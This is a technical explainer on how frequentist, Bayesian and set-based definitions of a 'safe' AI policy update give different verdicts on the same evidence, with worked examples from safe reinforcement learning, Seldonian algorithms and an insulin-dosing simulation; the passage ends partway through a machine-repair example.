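# Probabilistic and set-based definitions of a safe AI update

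## One deployment decision under three definitions of safety

In machine learning, a safe update replaces an AI system's decision rule with a new one, given some assurance that the new rule will perform acceptably. The evidence for this is limited because the new rule has not yet run in service. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, call this problem safe policy improvement. Engineers who replace the protection software in a nuclear plant and regulators who clear medical devices face much the same decision.

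"Safe" has at least three technical meanings here. In frequentist statistics, it describes an approval procedure that rarely errs. In Bayesian statistics, it describes an update that is probably good, given the evidence and a prior opinion. In robust optimisation, it describes an update that is good in every situation on a stated list. The same test results can meet one definition and fail another.

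### The decision and its vocabulary

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes a website where the policy picks an offer to show each time a customer visits. The reward is 1 if the customer accepts and 0 otherwise. The environment, M, is everything outside the policy that determines the results of its actions, including which customers arrive, how they react and whether they come back. Nobody knows M exactly. The expected performance ρ(π, M) is the average total reward that policy π would earn in M over infinitely many runs, which for the website means accepted offers per customer. Because ρ is an average, a policy with a high ρ can still have some very bad runs.

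The decision is whether to replace the baseline policy π_b, now in use, with a proposed policy π′, based on a dataset D of logs or trials. Keeping π_b because the evidence does not support the change is an abstention. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) returns "No Solution Found" in this case. Deploying an update that does not meet the safety requirement is a false approval, which a rule that always abstains never makes. Rejecting a good update forgoes an improvement, but safety definitions mostly ignore this mistake.

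### Three definitions

For now, the requirement is that the new policy does at least as well as the old one in the true environment: ρ(π′, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M). The error level δ is a small probability, such as 0.05.

A frequentist guarantee limits how often the procedure errs. Whatever the true environment in the assumed class, the procedure makes a false approval with probability at most δ over random datasets:

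For every M: P_D( deploy π′ and ρ(π′, M) < ρ(π_b, M) ) ≤ δ

Here the environment is fixed but unknown. The dataset is random, because another week of trials would have produced different data, so the verdict is random too. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe in this sense, but they replace the baseline's performance with a performance floor that the user chooses. They also call a policy safe, but say that this expresses a belief about the policy based on the data, not a property of the policy itself.

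A posterior guarantee starts from the data already in hand and treats them as fixed. The assessor describes uncertainty about M by a probability distribution, the prior, before looking at the data. Bayes' rule then reweights every candidate environment by how probable it made the data that in fact appeared, and the reweighted distribution is the posterior. The update is safe if

P( ρ(π′, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

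Now the environment is treated as random because the assessor is unsure of it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from a constraint of this form that tolerates a small loss.

The set-based guarantee has no probability in it at all. Someone states an uncertainty set Ξ, the collection of environments to treat as possible, and the update is safe if

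ρ(π′, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) for every M in Ξ

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) builds Ξ around an estimated model of the environment, including every alternative whose transition probabilities lie within a stated distance of the estimate. The guarantee holds in the real environment only if that environment belongs to Ξ. This is an assumption or, where the distances come from data, something that holds with some probability.

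### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose the current policy has been used long enough to establish that it fails in 1% of cases. The proposed policy completes 300 independent trials without failing. Let p be its true failure rate, so that ρ(π′, M) is 1 − p and the requirement is p ≤ 1%. The observed failure rate is zero, but p could still be higher.

The frequentist calculation asks how surprising such a clean record would be. A policy with failure rate p gets through 300 trials with probability (1 − p)^300, which at p = 1% comes to 4.9%. The 95% upper confidence limit u is the rate at which the probability would be exactly 5%:

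(1 − u)^300 = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.994%

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small clinical trials in which no patient was harmed, and they warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless. The 95% means that, over repeated datasets, limits computed this way are at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the rule is to deploy whenever u is at most 1%, the update passes.

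The update barely passes. The rule requires 299 trials without a failure, and one failure in the 300 would have raised the limit to about 1.57%. The rule is also likely to reject some good updates. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half that of the policy it would replace, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so the operator would reject it almost four times out of five.

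The technique also applies to language models. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute limits of this kind on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They saw no harmful answers with the model's randomness setting at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The sample with no harmful answers necessarily gave a lower limit of zero and an upper limit above zero.

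For the Bayesian calculation the assessor needs a prior over p. The usual choice is the Beta family. As Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain, a Beta(a, b) prior amounts to having already seen a failures in a + b trials, and after r failures in n new trials it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%, is Beta(1, 1). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes it as common in safety work (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses it for the failures of a driving system's components). After the 300 trials it turns into Beta(1, 301), and

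P(p ≤ 1% | D) = 1 − 0.99^301 = 95.1%

The update passes again. Now give the same data to an assessor whose prior is Beta(2, 50), perhaps because comparable updates have tended to fail a few per cent of the time; the mean of this prior is 3.8%. The posterior is Beta(2, 350), and

P(p ≤ 1% | D) = 1 − 0.99^351 − 351 × 0.01 × 0.99^350 = 86.6%

That is short of 95%, so this assessor keeps the baseline.

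Before the trials, the second assessor gave the claim "p is at most 1%" a probability of about 9%, while the uniform prior gave it only 1%. After the trials, the second assessor is the less confident of the two, because most of the uniform prior's weight was on failure rates above 10%, which 300 clean trials quickly rule out. The trials cannot easily settle whether p is just below or just above 1%. In that range the uniform prior is neutral, while the density of Beta(2, 50) peaks at 2% and falls to zero as p approaches zero.

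The choice of prior matters a good deal when no failures have occurred, and no prior is neutral. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another prior that statisticians use to express ignorance, gives about 98.6% on the same 300 trials. Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with a contrast agent, a drug that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The confidence calculation gives an upper limit of 1.8%. A prior with its mean at the old agent's rate and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below five times that rate gives a corresponding limit of 0.11%. They prefer the second figure because they think an analyst should use what is known, and they consider it absurd to start from a prior that puts half its weight on reaction rates above 50%.

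In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) list evidence that assessors of safety-critical software use to justify a prior, such as failure-free operation elsewhere, earlier detailed analysis of blocks of code, and the quality of the development process. This evidence seldom determines a whole prior distribution. Salako and Muhammad therefore propose that the assessor state only the probabilities that the evidence supports, consider every prior consistent with them, and report the worst posterior result. An assessor who could not choose between the uniform prior and Beta(2, 50) would report the worse of the two results, 86.6%, and abstain.

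*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assessor who uses the old software's reliability distribution as the prior for its successor gets overly optimistic predictions after testing, even if the successor is certain to be more reliable. Merely being confident that the new system is no worse also gives weak assurance. If the old failure rate is p_A and the assessor has confidence c that the new rate is no higher, the expected new rate before testing can be as large as 1 − (1 − p_A)c, which is 10.9% when p_A is 1% and c is 90%.

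### Twenty trials from a rare group

Suppose the operator then learns that 280 of the 300 trials were routine cases and 20 came from a rare group, such as an unusual kind of patient or a language the system rarely processes. The operator cannot guarantee that future cases will arrive in the same proportions, so it requires a failure rate of at most 1% for every mix of routine and rare cases.

An environment now consists of a failure rate for routine cases, a failure rate for rare ones, and a mix. The set Ξ lets the mix be anything and lets each failure rate run from zero up to its own confidence limit. Two limits give two chances to be wrong. To hold the total error at 5%, each limit takes half of it and has to be a 97.5% limit:

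Routine cases: 1 − 0.025^(1/280) = 1.31%

Rare cases: 1 − 0.025^(1/20) = 16.8%

The update fails the test. The worst environment in Ξ consists entirely of rare cases, and 16.8% of them fail. The update would also fail without that extreme, since the worst failure rate in the set is 2.3% if the mix of cases stays as it was in the trials, and 1.31% with routine cases alone. To pass, the policy would need 368 trials in each group, all without failures.

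*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) shows the same dependence on the mix. It tests a system that translates ordinary prose into a formal engineering language. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, which puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.5%, but the paper applies that limit only to cases from the same mixture of four language models used in the test.

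The set-based definition is only one cause of the refusal in the rare-group example. The other is that the requirement became stricter. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who looked at the rare group alone would have a Beta(1, 21) posterior, which gives a 19% probability that p is at most 1%, and would also refuse. A posterior guarantee can protect small groups if someone writes that protection into it. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) does this in work on military security assessments from the Vietnam War. In one of its examples, the baseline treats nobody, and the policy with the best posterior average treats everybody, including a subgroup for which the effect is highly uncertain. The paper's method limits the posterior probability that a randomly selected group does worse than under the baseline, which makes it more cautious about changing what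 happens to that subgroup.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Definition and assumption | Result of the 300 trials | Verdict | Clean trials needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist, 95% confidence | Upper limit 0.994% | Deploy | 299 |
| Posterior, uniform prior | 95.1% probability that p ≤ 1% | Deploy | 298 |
| Posterior, Beta(2, 50) prior | 86.6% probability that p ≤ 1% | Keep baseline | 422 |
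| Set-based, every mix of two groups | Worst case 16.8% | Keep baseline | 368 in each group |

Every row of the table is correct. All four assessors use the probability (1 − p)^n that a policy with failure rate p completes n trials without a failure. The frequentist finds the p at which this probability is 5%. The two Bayesians average over p with different weights. The last assessor does the frequentist's calculation separately for each group and then takes the worst combination. The data don't determine how to weight failure rates before testing or what mix of cases will arise in future. The verdicts differ because the assessors make different choices about these inputs.

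The assessors also all assume that the trials are independent, and their conclusions could all be wrong if they are not. Suppose the 300 trials were really 30 scenarios, each repeated ten times with almost no variation, so that a policy passes or fails all ten together. The evidence would then be equivalent to only 30 trials, and the 95% limit would be 9.5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make an assessment based on a failure-free record extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test if its failures are clustered. Change over time causes a similar problem, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate where the environment drifts.

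### How people misread "95% confidence"

In the frequentist calculation, "the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence" means that the test would pass an unacceptable update at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the update is 95% likely to be safe, though it is easily read that way. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 updates, of which 950 have an unacceptable failure rate of 1.1% and 50 have a failure rate of 0.1%. Each update gets 300 trials and is deployed if it never fails. An unacceptable update passes with probability 3.6%, so about 34 of them are deployed. An acceptable one passes with probability 74%, which adds about 37. Fewer than 5% of the unacceptable updates passed, as the confidence level requires, but they make up almost half of the updates deployed.

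To get from the 5% to the probability that a particular deployed update is safe, one needs a prior, in this case the proportion of bad updates in the queue. A Bayesian who knew the true proportion would have put the probability at 52%. The uniform prior's 95.1% is also badly wrong for this developer because the prior is misspecified, meaning that it gives too little weight to the truth.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the misreading the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and trace it to confusing what is known before the data arrive with what is known afterwards. Their simplest counterexample is a procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. It gives the interval from minus infinity to infinity if the first measurement is the larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The interval contains the true average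 half the time, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the true average. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether the stated probability applies to a particular interval after the sample is in, and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative."

According to *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, the difficulty arises when actual numbers replace the formula, because the interval is then no longer random and the quantity of interest never was. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* notes that assigning a probability to the particular case requires further assumptions in the form of a prior. In the 300-trial example, the mistake of reading confidence as probability is easy to miss because the 95% confidence and the 95.1% probability nearly coincide.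 The two are always close for a clean record and a uniform prior, since one formula has n where the other has n + 1. Anyone who reads the confidence level as a probability of safety is in effect assuming a uniform prior without stating it.

Training does not seem to correct this. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and about 2% rejected all six. Experience made almost no difference. Lytsy and colleagues note that a few statisticians have defended a reading close to the popular one, but hold that the usual frequentist theory does not justify a probability statement about an interval that has already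 been calculated.

### The requirement is a separate choice

A definition of safety specifies what kind of assurance the evidence must provide, but not how good the new policy has to be. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying reinforcement learning policies from test runs, sets these two requirements separately. Its confidence level deals with the uncertainty of a finite sample, and its reliability threshold expresses how much risk the deployer will tolerate. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% does not change the reliability threshold.

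The threshold can be absolute, such as a failure rate of at most 1%, or relative to the baseline. Littlewood and colleagues cite two relative rules. American device makers may win simplified clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave the system at least as safe as before. The threshold can also allow a non-inferiority margin, which is a loss of performance, fixed in advance, that an update may cause and still be approved. Any of these thresholds can be used with any of the definitions.

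In the 300-trial example, the absolute and relative requirements coincide because the baseline fails exactly 1% of the time. They differ once the rare group is considered. Suppose the current policy fails in 0.5% of routine cases and 8% of rare ones, which averages to 1% in the tested mix. This policy would violate the rule "at most 1% for every mix". The rule "no worse than the baseline for every mix" raises the allowed failure rate for rare cases from 1% to 8%, so 45 clean trials would be enough instead of 368. It lowers the allowed rate for routine cases to 0.5%, which would require 736 clean trials.

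Adding a margin can change the decision even when the data and the prior stay the same. If the update is allowed to be half a percentage point worse, so that any failure rate up to 1.5% is acceptable, the sceptical assessor's posterior probability under the Beta(2, 50) prior rises from 86.6% to 96.8%, and the update that failed now passes. Allowing this once may be harmless, but if each update in a series can be half a point worse than the one before, the losses can add up.

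## High-confidence policy improvement: limiting how often the procedure errs

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas et al., 2015) turned the frequentist definition into a working algorithm. The operator supplies a performance floor, an error level δ and logs from the current policy, and the algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found".

The 300 trials in the earlier example tested the proposed policy itself. Here the proposed policy has never run, and all the evidence comes from the policy it would replace.

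### From old logs to a verdict

The logs consist of complete runs. On a website, one run covers all of one customer's visits: the information available to the system at each visit, the offer it showed, the probability of that offer under the policy in use, and whether the customer accepted. The algorithm puts one fifth of the runs into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to pick one candidate policy. It then estimates the candidate's performance from the test set, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and returns the candidate if the result is at or above the floor.

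The estimate relies on importance sampling, which reweights old results according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. Suppose the old policy shows offer A with probability 0.8 and offer B with probability 0.2, and the candidate reverses these. A visit in which the old policy showed B would be four times as likely under the candidate, so its result counts four times. A visit with offer A counts a quarter. If a fraction a of customers accept A and a fraction b accept B, the weighted average tends towards

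0.8 × ¼ × a + 0.2 × 4 × b = 0.2a + 0.8b

which is the acceptance rate the candidate would achieve. For a run with several decisions, the weights multiply:

X = R × ∏ₜ π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here R is the total reward of the run, scaled between 0 and 1, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that policy π takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. The expected value of X is ρ(π′, M) for any M. The guarantee can cover so many environments because the operator needs no model of the customers.

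The drawback is that products of ratios become extreme. If the old policy showed B on all of a customer's 20 visits, that run would have a weight of 4²⁰, or about a trillion. Such runs almost never occur, so a typical dataset contains many values near zero and perhaps a few huge ones. Importance sampling also cannot evaluate actions that the old policy never takes. The estimate is then too low, which makes the procedure more likely to abstain. Theocharous and colleagues list the method's need for policies with some randomness as a limitation. In their work on bank websites, they had the new policy show its preferred offer 90% of the time and other offers otherwise.

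To choose a candidate, the algorithm uses the training data to predict the lower bound that each policy it considers would get on the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest estimated performance. If none is predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound. When there are few runs, this search tends to overfit, finding a policy that does very well on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce overfitting by blending the candidate with the old policy. If the old policy takes an action 40% of the time, an equal blend takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training data to check the result. A poor search can miss improvements, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

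### Why a second candidate can double the error

Suppose the algorithm skipped the data split and tested two unacceptable policies on all the data. Each test wrongly passes its policy with probability up to δ, and either error produces a false approval. If the two tests never err on the same dataset, the probability of a false approval can reach 2δ, or 10% when δ is 5%. If the errors were independent, it would be 9.75% for two policies and 64% for twenty. A real search compares far more policies than that, and it tends to select ones that look better on the data than they are.

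The split removes this problem because the test data play no part in choosing the candidate. Testing the candidate is therefore like testing a policy chosen before collecting the data, and that single test errs with probability at most δ. This bound holds for whatever candidate the training set produces, so it also holds on average over all training sets.

The drawback is that a fifth of the runs no longer help to narrow the bound, and the algorithm cannot test another candidate if its first one fails. An operator with a short list of candidates can instead test all of them on the full dataset. Testing each of the l candidates at the stricter error level δ/l keeps the total error at or below δ.

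### Three ways to compute the lower bound

Thomas and colleagues try three methods for the margin of uncertainty. The most cautious is a concentration inequality, a formula that limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, whatever the distribution of the data. Theirs requires only that the values be independent, share the same true mean and never be negative:

lower bound = X̄_c − s√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

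The algorithm cuts every value above a threshold c down to c. X̄_c is the average of the n resulting values, and s is their standard deviation. Cutting can only lower the true average, so it cannot make a policy look better than it is, and it limits the influence of any enormous weight. The last term lowers the bound sharply when the sample is small. At δ = 0.05, it subtracts 45% of c when n is 20 but only 0.4% when n is 2,000. The algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the values to choose c.

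Student's t-test subtracts less. It assumes the average is normally distributed, which becomes roughly true as the number of runs grows. The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by drawing 2,000 artificial samples from the real one and measuring how much their averages vary. The version in the paper also corrects for skew. The bootstrap estimate will be misleading if the real sample lacks important rare values.

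The paper calls an algorithm "safe" if its guarantee depends only on the assumption that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. In this standard model, the system may see only part of the situation, and the probabilities governing what happens next stay the same from run to run. An algorithm is "semi-safe" if it also relies on a "false but reasonable assumption", such as normality. Only the concentration inequality gives a safe algorithm.

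In a simulation, Thomas and colleagues compared lower bounds from a concentration inequality, the t-test and the bootstrap. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and computed a 95% lower bound on its mean with each method, repeating this 100,000 times. A bound errs when it is above the true mean, which a 95% bound is allowed to do 5% of the time. The concentration inequality's bound never erred, so it was more cautious than required. The bootstrap erred about 5% of the time at every sample size. The t-test erred less often than that in small samples and approached 5% in large ones.

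In the simulation, the concentration inequality had an error rate of zero where 5% is allowed, so it requires more data than the operator's standard calls for. But the simulation covers only one distribution, and a product of twenty ratios can be much more skewed than this one. Whether the t-test is conservative also depends on the direction of the skew. If the rare extreme values are high, a sample that misses them has a low average and gives a low bound, which is harmless. But a sample that misses rare, very bad outcomes makes the policy look better than it is. Thomas and colleagues warn that the error rates of both the t-test and the bootstrap can exceed δ for some distributions.

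### How much data the experiments needed

The paper tests the algorithm on three simulated problems, each with δ at 5% and the floor set to an estimate of the starting policy's performance. In the gridworld, a system crosses a four-by-four board and loses a point at every step. In mountain car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the marketing simulator, which Adobe fitted to data from a large company's website, the system chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per customer. If it chooses at random, customers click on about 0.38% of the advertisements.

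On mountain car, no change passed the concentration-inequality test with 50 runs. Changes did pass with 900 runs, or with 400 when the search used blending. The t-test needed fewer runs and the bootstrap fewest. With 5,000 runs, all three methods reached an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues also ran the algorithm repeatedly, letting each approved policy collect the data for the next decision. With the bootstrap, this version found improvements after as few as 50 runs. In the marketing simulator, they had to extend the experiment to about 3,000 customers to show how the concentration inequality performed. Updating in stages also gave better policies, because better policies gather more useful data. After 200 runs on mountain car, the single-step version with the t-test or bootstrap scored about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the repeated version scored between 0.7 and 0.86. Conservative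 policy iteration, an older method with a theoretical guarantee of steady improvement, would have needed more runs to make one change than the whole gridworld experiment contained.

There were no false approvals in the gridworld or the marketing simulator, and on mountain car the false approval rate was below 0.6% for every method. The marketing result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten repetitions. By the formula for a record without failures, ten repetitions without a false approval are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, while the gridworld's 100 are compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

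Two features of the experiments also mean that the theorem does not fully cover them. First, the repeated version reused old test data for later candidates, although those data had already influenced which policy ran next and which data the search used. Its guarantee is therefore exact only until the first change of policy, and only with the concentration inequality. Thomas and colleagues accepted this because the growing test set gives much tighter bounds, and they expected the added error to be small. Second, the floor was an estimate. If it is lower than the old policy's true performance, a new policy can exceed it and still perform worse than the old one.

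### Constraints that the user writes

A fall in average reward is only one kind of harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, let the user define the harm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, if it satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a is the learning algorithm, a(D) is the policy or model it produces from dataset D, and g measures undesirable behaviour, which is unacceptable when g is above zero. The user can add several such constraints, each with its own δ. The 2015 method is the special case in which g is the floor minus the policy's performance. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of this work, explains that the constraint is probabilistic because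 nobody can guarantee in general that a learning system will never misbehave.

For decision policies, the user only has to score outcomes and doesn't need to know which policies cause bad ones. A run might score −1 if something bad happened and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then has to show that the new policy's average score is no lower than the old one's. The framework also covers prediction. In one experiment with records from 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods overestimated men's university grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the gap between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% probability.

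The constraint applies to the algorithm rather than to its output, a choice Thomas and colleagues defend in the supplement to the *Science* paper. One alternative they considered was to require high confidence, given the data, that the returned policy is safe. If that confidence comes from ordinary confidence bounds, an algorithm that can choose among N policies may return an unsafe one with probability as high as min(1, Nδ), which extends the two-candidate problem to N candidates. This objection does not apply in the same way to a Bayesian posterior. If the prior is right, picking the best of many policies does not distort the posterior probability that the chosen one is safe.

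### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

Suitable values of CF and CR vary from person to person and are hard to find. If CR is too small, the doses are too large and blood sugar can fall dangerously low. Thomas and colleagues tested whether a Seldonian algorithm could adjust the settings for a simulated patient. They used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for such treatments.

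They assumed that a physician had proposed a range for each setting, and the simulated patient used a random pair of values from these ranges each day. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower ranges. Its goal was to keep blood sugar near the target without making low blood sugar more prevalent than under the physician's ranges. Because there were so few candidates, it did not split the data. It divided the 5% error level into 28 equal parts, one for each candidate and one for an upper bound on the score of the physician's ranges, so each bound had an error level of about 0.18%. The upper bound replaces the estimated floor that the 2015 experiments relied on. The algorithm computed its bounds with the t-test, so it is "quasi-Seldonian", the 2019 term for semi-safe.

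In 200 repetitions, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after one month of data and always found one after about five months. It never chose settings that made low blood sugar more common. A comparison algorithm without the constraint chose the candidate with the best estimated overall score. It changed the settings every time and often made low blood sugar worse, even though its score penalised low blood sugar. The comparison algorithm's error rate fell to roughly 5% with about 75 days of data. The Seldonian algorithm began to approve changes frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay in this case.

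The clean record deserves some caution. The scores are penalties, so the rare extreme values are bad days, and a t-test can be too optimistic when scores are skewed in that direction. The algorithm also used an approximate model of the patient, which made its estimates less variable. Without the model, its error rate was higher, though still well under 5%. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and say that a clinical version would need a better dosing formula and more realistic simulations.

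The approved settings also increased the patient's time with high blood sugar, which no constraint prohibited. When the researchers made high blood sugar the constraint instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 repetitions. They checked the 27 candidates and found this was correct, since each either broke the new constraint or lowered the overall score. A Seldonian algorithm protects against the harm the user specifies, but Thomas and colleagues state that it does not address behaviour the user never considered.

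### Keeping the baseline for some cases only

The 2015 algorithm accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. If a new policy is clearly better for some patients but doubtful for others, the algorithm must either give up the improvement or accept the doubtful part with it. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2026), Sawarni, Jin and colleagues describe an algorithm that can abstain in individual cases.

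Their method handles a single choice, such as whether to treat a patient. It finds the policy that looks best on half of the training data, then collects all the policies that look nearly as good. For each of these, it creates a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the best-looking one, because the data don't clearly favour either choice there. It uses the other half of the training data to select among these versions, giving each abstention a small bonus p. For a safe update, the baseline decides whenever the chosen policy abstains.

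A larger bonus leads to more abstention and a more modest update. Sawarni and colleagues try five values of p, from 0 to 0.20, and test the resulting policies on separate data, starting with the smallest bonus. Each test has an error level of δ/5, and the method returns the first policy to pass. Splitting the data and dividing the error level serve the same purposes as in the earlier algorithms. Because the lower bound uses a normal approximation, the method would count as semi-safe by the 2015 standard.

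The abstaining method was compared on synthetic data with two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one using a t-test and the other a finite-sample bound, and with a simple method that tests only the best-looking policy. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstaining method kept its false approvals at or below 5%. With 1,000 cases or more, it found improvements most often and its approved policies gained the most. With 500 cases or fewer, the simple method did better, likely in part because a test at the 1% level requires stronger evidence than a test at the 5% level. These were single decisions with known probabilities of treatment, so the comparison does not show how the methods would rank on long runs like those in the marketing simulator.

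### The guarantee describes the procedure

The guarantee needs no prior, but it holds only for environments in the assumed class, so its usefulness depends on which environments that class includes. A designer could make a t-test algorithm look rigorous by declaring that it applies only where averages are exactly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues say in the *Science* paper's supplement that designers should not do this when real problems will not meet the condition.

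In the earlier example of 1,000 submitted updates, almost half of the approvals were bad because most of the submissions were bad. Scarce data can also make a large share of approvals bad, because δ limits bad approvals as a share of all results, including abstentions. If the algorithm approves a change for only 6% of datasets, a 5% guarantee allows five out of every six approvals to be bad. Nothing like this happened in the insulin experiment, but the theorem does not rule it out.

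The error level δ also applies to one decision at a time. Theocharous and colleagues bound the probability of at least one false approval in k rounds by kδ. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

### Nothing obliges the algorithm to approve

A rule that always abstains satisfies every Seldonian constraint because it never makes a false approval. Thomas and colleagues call such an algorithm "trivially Seldonian" and say that designers should also judge an algorithm by how useful its results are. This makes usefulness part of the objective, so it is not guaranteed.

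Abstaining is harmless only if the baseline is acceptable. The insulin constraint compares each candidate with the physician's ranges, which included settings that caused frequent low blood sugar. An algorithm that never approved a candidate would have left those settings in use. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may be unsuitable for applications that need an answer other than "No Solution Found". They also leave open how an algorithm could report why it found no solution. The operator would want to know whether the constraints conflict, as they did when high blood sugar was the constraint, or whether another month of data would be enough.

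### The future has to resemble the past

Every bound in this section assumes that the next run comes from the same environment as the logs. Thomas and colleagues point out that this assumption is false in advertising, which is why companies often retrain their policies every day. They defend the semi-safe methods on the same grounds, arguing that assuming normality may be a minor fault compared with assuming that the environment stays the same.

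Theocharous and colleagues measured the problem on a hotel and entertainment company's website, following a newly designed policy over about 300,000 visits across several days. Its estimated click rate started at about 10%, fell almost to zero, and later returned to near its starting level. The difference between the first 100,000 visits and the next 60,000 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻³³). More data would not have helped an operator who approved the policy early. A steady click rate of 10% over 100,000 visits has a 95% lower bound of about 9.8%, but even a bound that tight does not rule out a later collapse. Data from a bank's website showed no such change, so the problem's severity varies by application.

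Drift affects a test against a fixed floor more than a comparison between policies. If customers lose interest in every offer, the new policy may fall below a floor based on last month's data and still do better than the old policy would have. A comparison fails only when the change affects the two policies differently.

One response is to forecast, as Theocharous and colleagues did by treating the estimated click rate as a time series and predicting its next value. On the hotel data, the typical error was 0.025, compared with 0.036 when averaging all past data, but forecasting made no difference on the bank data. The forecasts also had no guarantee. Theocharous and colleagues consider high-confidence forecasting infeasible "in complete generality" and suggest looking for applications whose structure limits how things can change. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists later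 work along these lines, including algorithms for environments that change over time, models trained in one city and used in another with different demographics, and training data that an adversary has corrupted.

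## The percentile criterion: safety as a posterior probability

A frequentist guarantee limits how often an approval procedure errs but does not give the probability that a particular update is good. Delage and Mannor (2010) built that probability into the choice of policy in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Designers usually estimate their model of the environment from data, so a policy often performs quite differently than they expected.

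The percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest performance level that it will probably reach:

maximise y over π and y, subject to P( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

When δ is 5%, y is the 5th percentile of the policy's performance across the environments the assessor still considers possible. The only uncertainty is about M, because ρ already averages over chance outcomes within each environment.

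The criterion doesn't limit how bad the remaining 5% can be, so a policy with a 4% posterior probability of ruin can score well. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an alternative by Chen and Bowling that draws N environments from the posterior and averages the policy's performance over the k worst. Unlike the percentile, this average falls when the worst cases get worse.

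### A factory deciding when to repair

Delage and Mannor use machine replacement as their example, and later papers reuse it. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) describes a factory with many machines that all wear out according to the same probabilities. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a machine earns 20 per period through seven stages of wear and nothing in the eighth. It earns 18 during a normal repair and 10 during a long one, and each period's earnings count 0.8 times as much as the previous period's. The policy that is best for the estimated wear probabilities does worse even when those estimates are only slightly off.

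Costs can be uncertain too. Suppose repairing a worn machine costs 100 on average, and the factory knows this figure to within a standard deviation of 2. Leaving the machine alone costs an estimated 90, but few machines have ever run that long, so the standard deviation is 20. If both uncertainties are independent and follow a normal distribution, the cost that the factory will stay below with 95% probability is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations:

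Repair: 100 + 1.645 × 2 = 103.3

Wait: 90 + 1.645 × 20 = 122.9

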